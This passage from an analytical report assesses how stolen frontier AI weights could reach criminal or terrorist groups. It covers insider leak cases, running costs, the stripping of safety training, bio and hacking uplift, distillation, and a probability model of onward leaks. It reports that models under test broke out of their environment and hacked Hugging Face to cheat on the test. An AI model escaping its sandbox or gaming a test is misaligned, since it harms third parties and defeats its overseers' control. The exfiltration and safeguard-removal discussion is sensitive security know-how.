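Insiders may also leak out of anger at their employer. Joshua Schulte, who wrote hacking software for the CIA, fell out with a colleague and came to believe that his managers had sided with the other man. In April 2016 he copied backups of the agency's hacking tools and internal documents, using administrator access that the agency thought it had revoked. WikiLeaks began publishing them in March 2017 under the name Vault 7. A jury convicted Schulte in 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for the leak and for possessing images of child sexual abuse. He denied the leak, so the account of his motive comes from prosecutors and from colleagues who testified about the feud.

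An internal CIA review estimated that he had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The range is wide because the agency hadn't been monitoring what people did on that network. Staff shared administrator passwords, and little prevented them from using removable drives. The reviewers wrote that if a foreign state had received the data and kept quiet, the CIA might still not have known about the loss.

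A leaker with a grudge is in some ways more dangerous than a seller. A seller has a reason to find one rich, discreet buyer, but a leaker who wants to humiliate an employer has a reason to give the secret to everyone. WikiLeaks at first held back most of the working code and published documents about it. A publisher given a stolen model could likewise release only proof of the theft, but an angry official who had the weights could post them without a publisher.

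### How the losses came to light

The cases differ a great deal in how long the secret was loose before outsiders or the owner found out.

| Case | Motive | Who received the secret | Delay before the loss emerged | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan | Money and status, perhaps also government policy | Iran, North Korea, Libya | About 16 years from the first known sale to public exposure | Informants and a diverted ship |
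| Williams | Money | A Russian broker, then at least one other user | 30 months from the first sale | The code turned up with a foreign broker |
| Coruna | Unknown | A surveillance firm's customer, suspected Russian spies, criminals | Unknown | Google caught people using it |
| Chinese espionage tools | Probably money | Apparently nobody besides the operator | A few months | The attack itself |
| Vault 7 | Grievance | WikiLeaks, then everyone | About 11 months | WikiLeaks published it |

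In each case with a known cause, someone noticed that the secret had got out before the owner's security caught the insider. That is partly because thefts that security prevents seldom make the news. But Trenchant's network was isolated and the CIA is a spy agency, so both had taken precautions that a thief state might take with a stolen model.

A sold model might produce no such warning, because its users don't expose the weights to their victims the way they would expose an exploit. The delay could easily be longer than the 30 months Williams had.

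### What is different about selling weights?

The most obvious difference is size, since an exploit is small enough to email while a frontier model's weights might fill two terabytes. A limit on outgoing network traffic would make the weights slow to send over the internet, but it wouldn't stop someone from copying them to a drive plugged into a machine that can access them. An ordinary portable hard drive, writing about 100 megabytes a second, could copy a two-terabyte model in five or six hours. Whoever copies the weights could also store each weight less precisely, which can shrink the file to about a quarter of its size with a modest loss of quality.

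A watchful employer has a much better chance of catching someone who needs hours to copy a model than someone who needs seconds to copy an exploit. The employer could disable the ports that drives plug into, search people at the door, or split the weights among several machines so that no one person can reach all of them. These measures work only if the employer uses them. If the upper figure in the CIA's review is roughly right, Schulte took several times as much data as a two-terabyte model contains.

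After that, almost everything is easier for a seller of weights than it was for Khan. His customers bought designs and parts, then had to learn to make the machines work. Iran took nearly two decades after its first purchase to enrich uranium, and Libya never managed it. Somebody who buys a model can use it without knowing how its developer trained it, much as the thieves used Coruna without being able to write it. If the seller includes the software that runs the model, a few competent engineers with enough specialised computers could probably have it working within days.

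A model also needs no maintenance from the seller, so someone selling weights could take a single payment and never contact the buyer again. Exploits, by contrast, can fail as soon as the maker of the target software issues a fix, so Operation Zero spread its payments to Williams over time and offered him more if he kept the code working. One contract included at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. Those arrangements kept him in regular contact with the buyer and left a trail of payments and messages for investigators.

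A seller can also show that a model works without giving it away, which is harder to do with an exploit. A buyer who has examined an exploit may be able to copy it, so one side has to trust the other. The seller of a model can run it on a rented server and let the buyer send it questions. A cautious buyer would suspect the seller of forwarding the questions to the developer's ordinary service, but could check by asking for things that service refuses to do.

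Exclusive access to a stolen model is hard to sell. Governments pay more for an exploit that nobody else has, partly because each additional user makes the software's maker more likely to discover the flaw. Neither a seller of stolen weights nor the buyer's own staff can prove that the weights will be sold only once. But a gang that wants to write better attack software loses little if another gang has the same model, because using a model doesn't wear it out. The buyer could sell copies to recover part of the price, undercutting the original seller. Later sales would probably be cheaper than the first and harder to trace.

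### Who would pay?

Other governments could probably pay the most. A state that wants to catch up in AI could use the model for research, espionage and its own companies, and has the computers to run it. Exploit prices give some idea of the sums involved. In September 2023, Operation Zero offered up to $20 million for certain ways of breaking into phones. These were for a customer in a non-NATO country, according to Zero Day. A frontier model can do far more than one exploit, though free models limit what anyone would pay for it.

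A successful extortion gang could also afford to pay millions, and it has an obvious use for a model that is good at hacking. Most terrorist groups have less money and fewer engineers. A large organisation with a state sponsor, such as Hezbollah, is an exception, but its sponsor might give it what it wants for free.

An insider also has reasons besides money to sell to another state rather than to criminals or terrorists. A foreign intelligence service has practice in meeting sources secretly and may be able to offer them a new home. It also wants to keep the purchase quiet, because discovery would infuriate the original thief and might lead the developer to improve its defences. A criminal gang could cheat or blackmail the seller, or give up the seller's name for a shorter sentence. If a terrorist group used the model in a massacre, several governments would search for whoever had supplied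 it. Most people who would betray an employer for money probably still wouldn't want to help anyone release a plague.

Selling to a state is also dangerous. An official who gives a foreign power a secret weapon against their own country's enemies still commits treason, and a spy inside the foreign intelligence service may report the sale to the official's government. An anonymous sale on a criminal forum can look safer to someone who doesn't know any foreign agents. The person who offered the Tianjin supercomputer files advertised them openly and asked for only hundreds of thousands of dollars, which many gangs could pay.

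Sellers therefore have some preference for states, but only in the first sale. A gang that can't match a government's price for a new model could wait and buy a copy once a newer model has made it cheap, and its victims' defences may not have improved much by then.

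## What would a terrorist or criminal group gain from a leaked model?

To use a stolen model, a terrorist or criminal group needs the complete files, computers with enough memory to hold them, software to run the model, and at least one person who can set it all up.

### Getting it to run

Memory is the main expense. A model draws on its weights for every word it produces, so to run at normal speed they must all sit in the fast memory attached to specialised AI chips. A model with one trillion weights, each taking up one byte, needs one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) to hold them. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2025, is about this size.

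AI servers usually hold eight chips. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a server has 640 gigabytes and the model needs two servers. The newer H200 has 141 gigabytes, so a server has 1,128 gigabytes, which is just enough to hold the model with a little room left for the text it is processing.

Rental companies have recently charged roughly $3 to $6 an hour for a chip of this class, though prices vary with demand. A server with eight chips therefore costs about $580 to $1,150 a day, and two servers cost twice that. The cost grows in proportion to the model's size. A model with five trillion parameters would need about five H200 servers, at $2,900 to $5,800 a day, and fast connections between them. Storing each weight in half a byte would roughly halve the cost. A successful extortion gang could afford any of this. The attacker who used Chinese espionage tools against a South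 Asian software company demanded $2 million, which would pay for the five servers for most of a year even at the higher price.

Rental companies keep records, so a cautious group might prefer to buy its own hardware. A new eight-chip server costs several hundred thousand dollars and uses around 10 kilowatts, about as much electricity as eight American homes. A group that can tolerate slow answers needs much less hardware. Many large models use only a small fraction of their weights for each word, so they can run from the ordinary memory of a big office server at perhaps a few words a second. That is fast enough to answer a chemist's questions, but far too slow for attacking dozens of companies at once.

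Free software already runs most open-weight models, those whose developers have published the weights. It won't run a frontier model with an unpublished architecture until somebody adapts the software, which could take skilled engineers some time. But a state that stole such a model would have to do that work for its own use, so a copy that came from the state might include the software needed to run it. A gang that stole only the weights from the developer wouldn't have that software.

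The rest has become fairly routine. After a break-in in July 2026, Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2 on its own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), the analysis took hours instead of days. A typical gang has far fewer AI engineers than Hugging Face, but it needs only a few.

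Panellists at a conference described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) worried that "a broad range of actors" could adapt or weaponise stolen models. At first, few groups would have the hardware to run the largest models at full speed, but others could use them too if one of those groups sold access.

### Which safeguards would be left?

The developer's account checks, filters and monitoring run on its own computers, so the only safeguard in a stolen copy would be the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. That training mostly changes how the model responds and leaves its underlying knowledge in place. Uren cites research from May 2026 showing that people can remove the safeguards of open-weight models quickly and easily.

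Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet, measured the difference in 2026 by sending 27 leading models almost 2,500 prompts, with no follow-up messages. According to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026), about a third of the answers gave a would-be attacker usable help, and open models without their safety controls complied with almost every request. Models with safety controls therefore don't refuse reliably, but removing the controls still makes a big difference.

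For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging a published model by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it after retraining, and not by how it behaves on release. The same standard suits a stolen model. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) suggests how far apart the two can be. It grades nine developers' models on chemical and biological safety, among other things. These are the scores for five of them, out of 100, where a higher score is safer:

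| Developer | Refuses direct requests for chemical or biological harm | Withholds specific, useful help with weapons | Lacks hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 94 | 77 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 96 | 69 | 5 |
| Z.ai | 95 | 30 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 51 | 8 | 1 |
| Mistral | 19 | 0 | 8 |

The companies' models have nearly the same knowledge, despite enormous differences in what they will output. The behavior behind Anthropic's good scores in the first two columns would therefore give little protection once somebody had the weights. However, the last column comes from multiple-choice questions, which nearly every modern model answers well, so it doesn't show which models could help a person whose experiment keeps failing.

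A developer can also leave the most dangerous scientific material out of the training data. That protection would survive a theft much better, because retraining can't bring out knowledge the model never acquired, though an expert could try to teach it that material. Judging by the last column, none of these developers has done this thoroughly.

### Biological weapons

Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so researchers test models with written plans, exam questions and harmless laboratory work. The results depend heavily on which of these they use.

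In a test Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, access to the model greatly improved people's written plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Small groups of people had up to two days to draft a plan. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. But the graders marked only the documents, and a plan that scores well may not work in a laboratory.

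Models also do well on exam questions. In 2025, SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation, and its collaborators wrote a test about practical virology problems that researchers normally learn to solve in the lab. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%.

AI helped much less in the best test of hands-on work. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They attempted harmless tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from genetic material. One group could use leading AI models and the internet, while the other had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core steps, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group.

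Those percentages amount to four or five people in each group, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. AI may have somewhat lowered people's chances or more than doubled them. Even with a chatbot's help, beginners in mid-2025 clearly did not become competent virologists.

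Those models are now badly out of date, and anyone can download better ones. For newer models, the public evidence relies more on developers' own judgments. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that early in 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. By August, Anthropic thought that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups. Failing to rule out such help is much weaker evidence than showing that it happens, but the concern has clearly moved from beginners towards people who already have some expertise.

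A group with a leaked model still faces many obstacles. It has to obtain the starting material, buy equipment without attracting attention, practise until the work succeeds, make enough of the agent and spread it effectively. It also has to keep everyone involved quiet throughout.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how hard biological and chemical attacks are, and what kind of group a model might help. In the early 1990s it had a lot of money, its own laboratories and members with scientific training. It tried to attack Tokyo with anthrax but used a harmless strain meant for vaccines, and nobody died. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin killed 13 people. Aum had already overcome most of the obstacles that a model can't remove. Its anthrax attack failed because of technical mistakes, and a knowledgeable adviser might have caught some of them. *Non-Great-Power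 Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports that the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, has warned about this kind of help with failed experiments.

### Hacking

For hacking, the evidence comes from real crimes. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse of Claude that it had disrupted between the previous December and August. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, summarises the cases:

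- People working with the extortion group ShinyHunters went from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.
- In another attack, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours.
- A Chinese-speaking group, with two undergraduates among its operators, went after about 50 organisations. One of its automated processes turned up more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

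None of the intrusions relied on a new technique. The attackers mostly got in with stolen passwords or through devices that nobody had updated, as hackers did long before AI. Claude made them faster and let one person handle dozens of victims at once. We don't know how the same people would have done without Claude, and Anthropic can only report the misuse it noticed, so these cases show what is possible but not how much AI helps attackers on average.

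The criminals in these cases achieved all this with models on sale to the public, while Anthropic was filtering their requests and closing their accounts. Only one case, a distillation campaign, involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model families. With a leaked Mythos, the same people would have had a stronger model and no risk of losing their accounts.

An accident at OpenAI gives some idea of what such a model could do. In July 2026 the company was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, with their safeguards turned off. The models broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2 to investigate the break-in. Uren expected open-weight models to be capable of similar attacks before long.

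Some criminals already want better models than the ones on sale. Anthropic's report describes a Russian-speaking group that stole working access keys for several AI companies' models, then targeted roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, trying to get access to an unreleased version of Claude. Riley reports that every attempt failed. There is no sign that the group tried to steal the weights, but it would presumably have been interested in buying a copy.

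As with biology, the model doesn't do all the work. An extortionist still has to persuade victims to pay, and must then launder the money and avoid arrest. But criminal groups have done those things for years, and a model that finds more victims lets them use the same skills more often.

### Who would gain most?

An amateur acting alone has the most to learn from a model and is the least likely to get the weights. Nobody has much reason to sell a frontier model to someone who has no money and probably couldn't run it at full speed. Amateurs would benefit mainly if somebody published the model or sold cheap access to it. Ordinary chatbots already give them some help. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked, according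 to *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026).

Professional hacking gangs are the most likely to benefit, because they can use a better model to make more money almost immediately. They would also value the privacy of running the model themselves, since companies that sell access to models keep a record of every request and may work with the police.

Armed groups use AI too, but mostly for things that don't need a frontier model. Former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, told Juelich that they had begun using AI years earlier, and the group uses it in combat and daily life. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* lists propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses, and predicts that the overall effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". An article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should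 take conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological and nuclear ones. A leaked frontier model would add little to what these groups can get for free to plan a bombing or translate a leaflet.

The worrying exception is an organisation like Aum, with money, laboratories and people who know some science. There have been very few such groups, but a model could help one succeed in a biological attack that would otherwise fail, so they matter far out of proportion to their number.

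### How much better is a stolen model than a free one?

A group that receives a stolen model gains only what that model can do beyond the best open-weight model available at the time. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the most advanced models, depending on the measure. According to Uren, the institute compared Chinese models released in mid-April with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5.

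The gap may have narrowed the same month, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to release its weights. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world overall. DW reported that it rivalled Claude Fable 5 on important benchmarks, though Moonshot said K3 still trailed the best closed models. American companies have released stronger models since, so K3's ranking in July is a poor guide to the gap in December. Four to seven months remains the best public estimate, though the gap probably varies a good deal from one ability to another.

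Small differences on a benchmark can also matter more to an attacker than to an ordinary customer. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete about 36% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete about 8%. Real attackers can often retry a failed step, which narrows the gap, but long tasks still tend to magnify a modest advantage.

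The gap is wider for models that a developer hasn't released. The estimate of four to seven months compares open-weight models with ones whose existence is public. A state with access to a developer's network could take a newer model, such as the unreleased one in the Hugging Face break-in. If a gang got a copy quickly, it might have a much better model than any its victims could use to defend themselves.

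For biological weapons, whether a model is good enough at all may matter more than whether it is a few months ahead. Anthropic had doubts about Opus 4.6 in early 2026. If open-weight models trail by no more than seven months in biology as well, models of similar ability were free to download by autumn. In that case, a terrorist group would gain almost nothing from a stolen copy of Opus 4.6. A newer stolen model would still help if its improvements include the skills the group lacks.

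A gang can also use free models cheaply without owning any hardware. In July, Fortune (2026) listed these prices per million output tokens: $50 for Claude Fable, $15 for Kimi K3, $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. Running a stolen trillion-parameter model for a day might cost a gang about $1,000. The same money would buy 67 million tokens (about 50 million words) from K3, or more than a billion tokens from DeepSeek. A gang that worried about the hosting company's records could download an open-weight model and run it on the same servers it would have needed for the stolen one.

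So a stolen model has to be clearly better than the free ones to justify the trouble and the risk. In July Uren reported that Washington was considering sanctions on Chinese AI companies and Beijing was considering export controls on their models. He suspected that the flow of capable, free open-weight models would soon end. If he is right, the gap between free models and frontier models will widen, and a leaked frontier model will be worth more to criminals and stay valuable for longer.

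### Distillation

Some of the capabilities of American models may already be reaching the public without anyone stealing weights. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies said the companies had sent millions of requests to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024 and trained their own models on the answers. Moonshot allegedly used 18 American models, including Fable 5, for Kimi K2 and K3.

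The agencies said the companies avoided notice by spreading requests over many accounts and going through resellers and cloud services. They called distillation the core of the companies' AI strategy and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also acknowledged that distillation is a normal technique in legitimate research.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless, saying distillation was "a common practice" worldwide and that the United States wanted a monopoly on AI. It threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies. The Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to the country's own technological strength. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. The Commerce Ministry had answered similarly when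 American officials first accused Moonshot over K3. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* points out that the ministry denied the distillation while arguing that everybody does it.

Even if the companies distilled American models, they may not owe most of their progress to it. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, wrote that distillation could not explain away K3's performance. His view carries some weight because OpenAI had complained about Chinese distillation and would gain from blaming it. According to Uren, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert also thinks people overstate the effect of distillation.

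Unlike someone who steals a model, the maker of a distilled one has seen only the original's answers, so the distilled model picks up the abilities its maker asked about. TechRadar says it inherits selected behaviours and runs on modest hardware. Sunny Cheung, a researcher who studied the Chinese military's use of distillation, said it is fairly easy to get a model to produce the right output and much harder to teach it the reasoning behind the answer. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, was careful to say that distilled models "appear to match" American ones, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

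The original developer's filters also limit what anyone can distil. If Anthropic blocks a question about making a pathogen more dangerous, the Chinese company gets no answer to train on. Someone with the weights could get that answer once the model stopped refusing. Distillation therefore probably passes on coding ability much better than the ability to help with weapons. DeepSeek's models already contain plenty of hazardous knowledge, presumably from ordinary training data, so distillation may not need to supply the basic facts.

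A distilled model is worse than the original, but it can reach far more people. All six companies have published weights. When one of them publishes a distilled model, a criminal or terrorist can download it the same day without knowing a spy or paying a broker. If a state published stolen weights, anyone could download the original just as easily. Most states have good reasons not to do that, while Chinese companies have had commercial reasons to publish their own models regularly.

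### What would a first attack look like?

In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper, Antonia Juelich and others. The paper examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two fictional scenarios.

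Terrorists would probably use a commercial chatbot or an open-weight model, judging by the evidence on what they can easily obtain. A writer in War on the Rocks argued in March 2026 that free models will drive many of the AI dangers short of human extinction, because they work well and get less scrutiny than the leading companies' models. A group can get a chatbot or an open-weight model within hours today, but it could get a stolen frontier model only if a state lost or shared its copy and the group heard about it. A stolen model is therefore an unlikely choice for the first attack, though a later group might choose one after trying the free models and finding that they weren't good enough.

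## How likely is the whole chain from state theft to non-state possession?

There seems to be no published forecast of how often a model stolen by a state would reach terrorists or criminals. A rough calculation is still useful because it shows which links in the chain matter most. Every input in the examples below is illustrative.

### The calculation

Take a single frontier model and three chances:

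- *D*, the chance that a non-state actor steals the weights directly from the developer
- *S*, the chance that a state steals them (in the earlier formula about Anthropic's exclusion, *S* stood for harm)
- *q*, the chance that the state's copy then reaches a non-state actor while it still matters

The weights stay away from non-state actors only if both routes fail. If the routes are independent, we can multiply the chances of failure, so the chance that at least one non-state actor gets the model is:

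1 − (1 − *D*)(1 − *Sq*)

The value of *q* depends on how long the copy has to stay put. Let *h* be the yearly rate of onward transfer of any kind, and *T* the number of years for which the model is clearly better than what the recipient could download for free. If *h* is constant, then:

*q* = 1 − e^(−*hT*)

*h* is the sum of the rates of gifts to proxies, leaks and sales, since these are separate causes. Ten storage sites, each with a 1% chance of losing the model in a year, would give an *h* of about 0.10.

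Suppose that *S* is 50%, *h* is 0.10 and *T* is one year. Then *q* is about 9.5% and *Sq* is about 4.8%. Now suppose the developer improves its defences against criminals and its own staff, but not against states:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Direct theft (*D*) | 20% | 2% |
| Theft by a state, then onward transfer (*Sq*) | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Chance that a non-state actor gets the model | 24% | 7% |
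| State route's share of *D* + *Sq* | 19% | 70% |

The improvement is well worth having because it removes more than two-thirds of the risk. But most of the remaining risk now comes through states, and even perfect security against criminals would leave a risk of 4.8%.

The state route is the larger one when *Sq* > *D*, or equivalently when:

*q* > *D*/*S*

For the state route to be the likelier one, *q* would have to exceed 40% before the improvement, which would take a very leaky state, but only 4% afterwards. At a leak rate of 0.10, *q* reaches 4% after about five months. That is close to the gap between frontier and open-weight models, which the UK's AI Security Institute put at four to seven months and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts at about six. With these inputs, the two routes are about equally likely if a stolen model stops mattering once open-weight models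 catch up. If the stolen model matters for longer, the state route is clearly likelier.

### More than one thief

Several states might steal the same model, or one might sell it to others, as Banerjee suggests. If three states hold copies and each has the same leak rate of 0.10 per year, the chance that at least one of them leaks the model within a year is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%. If each state instead has only a 50% chance of stealing the model, the figure is about 14%.

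Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) write in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that after a theft, the victim's government might need an agreement with everyone who holds the weights. If one careful state stole them, it could perhaps be persuaded to guard its copy, but if three states did, the risk of further spread would depend most on the least careful one.

### Which inputs matter most?

Starting from the improved developer, with a total of 6.7%, we can change one input at a time:

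| Input | Low value | Total | High value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *D* | 0.5% | 5.2% | 20% | 24% |
| *S* | 10% | 2.9% | 90% | 10% |
| *h* | 0.01 | 2.5% | 0.5 | 21% |
| *T* | 4 months | 3.6% | 5 years | 21% |

*D* has the widest effect, but the developer can do a lot about it. Raising *S* from 50% to certainty can only double the estimate for the state route, so settling whether theft by a state is likely or nearly certain wouldn't improve the estimate much. The leak rate *h* is a bigger problem because nobody knows it to within a factor of ten. When *h* and *T* are small, *q* is roughly *h* × *T*, so a tenfold error in *h* produces a nearly tenfold error in the estimate for the state route.

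The value of *T* depends on what the recipient wants to do. A gang that wants the best hacking tool may lose interest in a stolen model within six months, whereas a model that can help with a pathogen could stay useful for years if free models can't.

The errors also compound, so two sets of inputs can give very different results for the state route without either set being absurd. The probability is 0.2% with *S* at 20%, *h* at 0.02 and *T* at six months, and 41% with *S* at 90%, *h* at 0.3 and *T* at two years.

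Other risk estimates have the same problem. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) splits an extortion attack into twelve steps and gives each a low, a most likely and a high probability. The probabilities for getting into the victim's network, for example, are 25%, 60% and 90%. Multiplying the twelve most likely values gives about 2%. The low values give 0.02% and the high ones 21%, although it is very unlikely that all twelve would be low or high together.

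A constant leak rate is also a simplification, because the rate would probably start low and rise as the state made more copies. If it climbed steadily from zero to 0.20 over the first year, the average would still be 0.10, but the chance of a leak in the first six months would be 2.5% instead of 4.9%. If the model were out of date after six months, assuming a constant rate would roughly double the estimated danger.

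### When the two routes are not independent

The security weaknesses that help states steal AI models also help non-state thieves. The experts at the Federation of American Scientists event worried that many AI companies still had security closer to that of a university or a start-up, which left them open to outside hackers, insiders and undetected break-ins. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes foreign governments recruiting insiders, and applicants using stolen identities and AI-generated images to get remote IT jobs. An employee willing to copy a model's weights for a foreign government might also sell them to a gang.

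This hardly changes the total. Suppose we don't know whether a developer's security is weak (*D* = 35%, *S* = 90%) or strong (*D* = 5%, *S* = 10%), and think both equally likely. The averages are 20% and 50%, as in the example before the improvement. The total is 23.2%, compared with 23.8% if the routes were independent. It is slightly lower because the two thefts now tend to happen to the same developer, and a second route to criminals adds nothing to the total if they already have the model.

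The effect that blocking one route has on the other matters more. Better protection against criminals should also hinder some spies. If the improvement that cuts *D* to 2% also cuts *S* from 50% to 40%, the total falls to just under 6% instead of 7%. But criminals who can no longer steal from the developer may try to buy the model from someone inside the state that stole it. If their offers doubled the leak rate to 0.20 and *S* stayed at 50%, the total would be 11%. The improvement would still more than halve the risk, but the original calculation would have overstated the benefit.

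### What the historical cases can tell us about the leak rate

The obvious way to estimate *h* is to look at what happened to other dangerous things that states held. The table includes LLaMA for comparison, although Meta is a company and shared the weights willingly. The delays don't all measure the same interval, because different dates are known in each case.

| Item | First holder | Recipient | Route | Delay |
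|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge designs | Pakistan, which had them from Urenco | Iran, North Korea, Libya | Sale by Khan's network | About 12 years to the first known sale |
| EternalBlue | NSA | Everyone, including criminals, North Korea and Russia | Unknown, then publication | Several years in the NSA's hands, then weeks until criminals used it |
| Two other NSA tools | NSA | Two Chinese espionage groups | Probably captured in use | Unknown |
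| CIA hacking tools | CIA | WikiLeaks, then everyone | Angry employee | About 11 months from copying to publication |
| Eight exploit components | Trenchant | A Russian broker, then at least one other user | Sale by a manager | Unknown |
| Coruna | Probably an American contractor | A surveillance firm's customer, suspected Russian spies, criminals in China | Unknown | About 10 months from first sighting to criminal use |
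| Chinese espionage tools | Spies linked to China | An extortionist, probably one of their own | Private use by an insider | About 4 months from first known use |
| Missiles | Iran | Hezbollah, the Houthis | Deliberate supply | None to speak of |
| Chemical weapons | Iran | Nobody, as far as outsiders know | None | More than 15 years without a known transfer |
| LLaMA | Meta | Everyone | Approved users had copies, and somebody posted it | About a week |

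Only the centrifuge designs and perhaps Coruna passed through a state that had taken them from someone else. Khan's known customers were all governments, and Google Threat Intelligence Group could not tell how Coruna reached the criminals. So the record contains at most one case, the doubtful one of Coruna, in which something stolen by a state went on to reach a non-state group.

Some recipients are hard to classify. The broker that bought the Trenchant components is a private company, but Uren notes that it claims to resell to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government. Onward transfer to non-state actors looks more common if the broker is counted as one than if it is counted as an arm of the Russian state.

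The bigger difficulty is that the table is incomplete. Some leaks never become public, and outsiders took about three years to notice that Buckeye had an NSA tool. If only one leak in five comes to light, the true rate is five times the visible one. The table also leaves out most thefts that led to no further leak, and there are probably many more of these than of hidden leaks. For example, American officials have long blamed China for stealing design data on the F-35 fighter, and no gang or terrorist group is known to have received it. Leaving out hidden leaks makes *h* look too low, while leaving out these thefts makes it look too high, and we can't tell which effect is larger.

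Even a complete record might leave the leak rate uncertain. Suppose historians could follow 30 stolen secrets for a year each and found that none had leaked. If the true rate were 0.10 a year, as in the examples, they would still see no leaks about 5% of the time, so this record would only just count as evidence against that rate. Model weights also differ from fighter designs in ways that could raise or lower the rate, such as the number of people who could use a copy.

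### Forecasts of theft and leakage

Forecasters have paid more attention to the first link, theft from the developer. In Dean (2025), *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, China steals the leading American model in early 2027. Dean also polled professionals at AI security workshops and found a "strong consensus" that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, which he took as a sign that security was far too weak. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes a 2025 report that similarly found security at the leading companies "completely inadequate to withstand nation state attacks".

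These judgements suggest that *S* is substantial, but they are about any frontier model over several years, while *S* is about one particular model. If there were ten such models and the thefts were independent, an 80% chance that a state steals at least one would imply only about a 15% chance for each. But a state that has found a way into a company may well steal several models, so 15% is probably too low.

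Dean also counts a company as secure against a given class of attacker if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attempt to steal its weights within two months. A company that only just met this standard for criminal groups and faced four serious attempts a year would have about a 19% chance of losing its weights that year. The *D* of 2% in the worked example would therefore require much better security or very few serious attempts.

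Dean also expects China to guard its own models better after the theft. He forecasts that it will concentrate its AI development in a single zone and reach the highest level of weight security in late 2027, a few months before the United States. If he is right, *h* could be far below 0.10. But his forecast assumes China is racing towards superhuman AI, which would give it unusually strong reasons to tighten security. The forecast doesn't apply to a state that steals a model for its hackers and drone makers.

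Bets on prediction markets are mostly about whether somebody will announce a theft. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, had a market on whether Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would say before 2027 that a cyberattack had taken a proprietary model's weights. It stood at 41% around May 2026. One automated trader betting against it put the chance at about 25%, on the grounds that a thief had to succeed and take weights, not just other data, and the company then had to admit it. The market price is a poor guide to whether a theft will happen, because a company could keep quiet about one.

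Another Manifold market gave a 50% chance that someone would publicly blame a Russian actor for stealing frontier weights before 2030, but so little money was staked on it that the figure means almost nothing. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 14 people gave a 7% chance that somebody would confirm before 2027 that the AI models behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had taken OpenAI weights. If the models did take them, it would be a new kind of direct theft, because no human carried it out.

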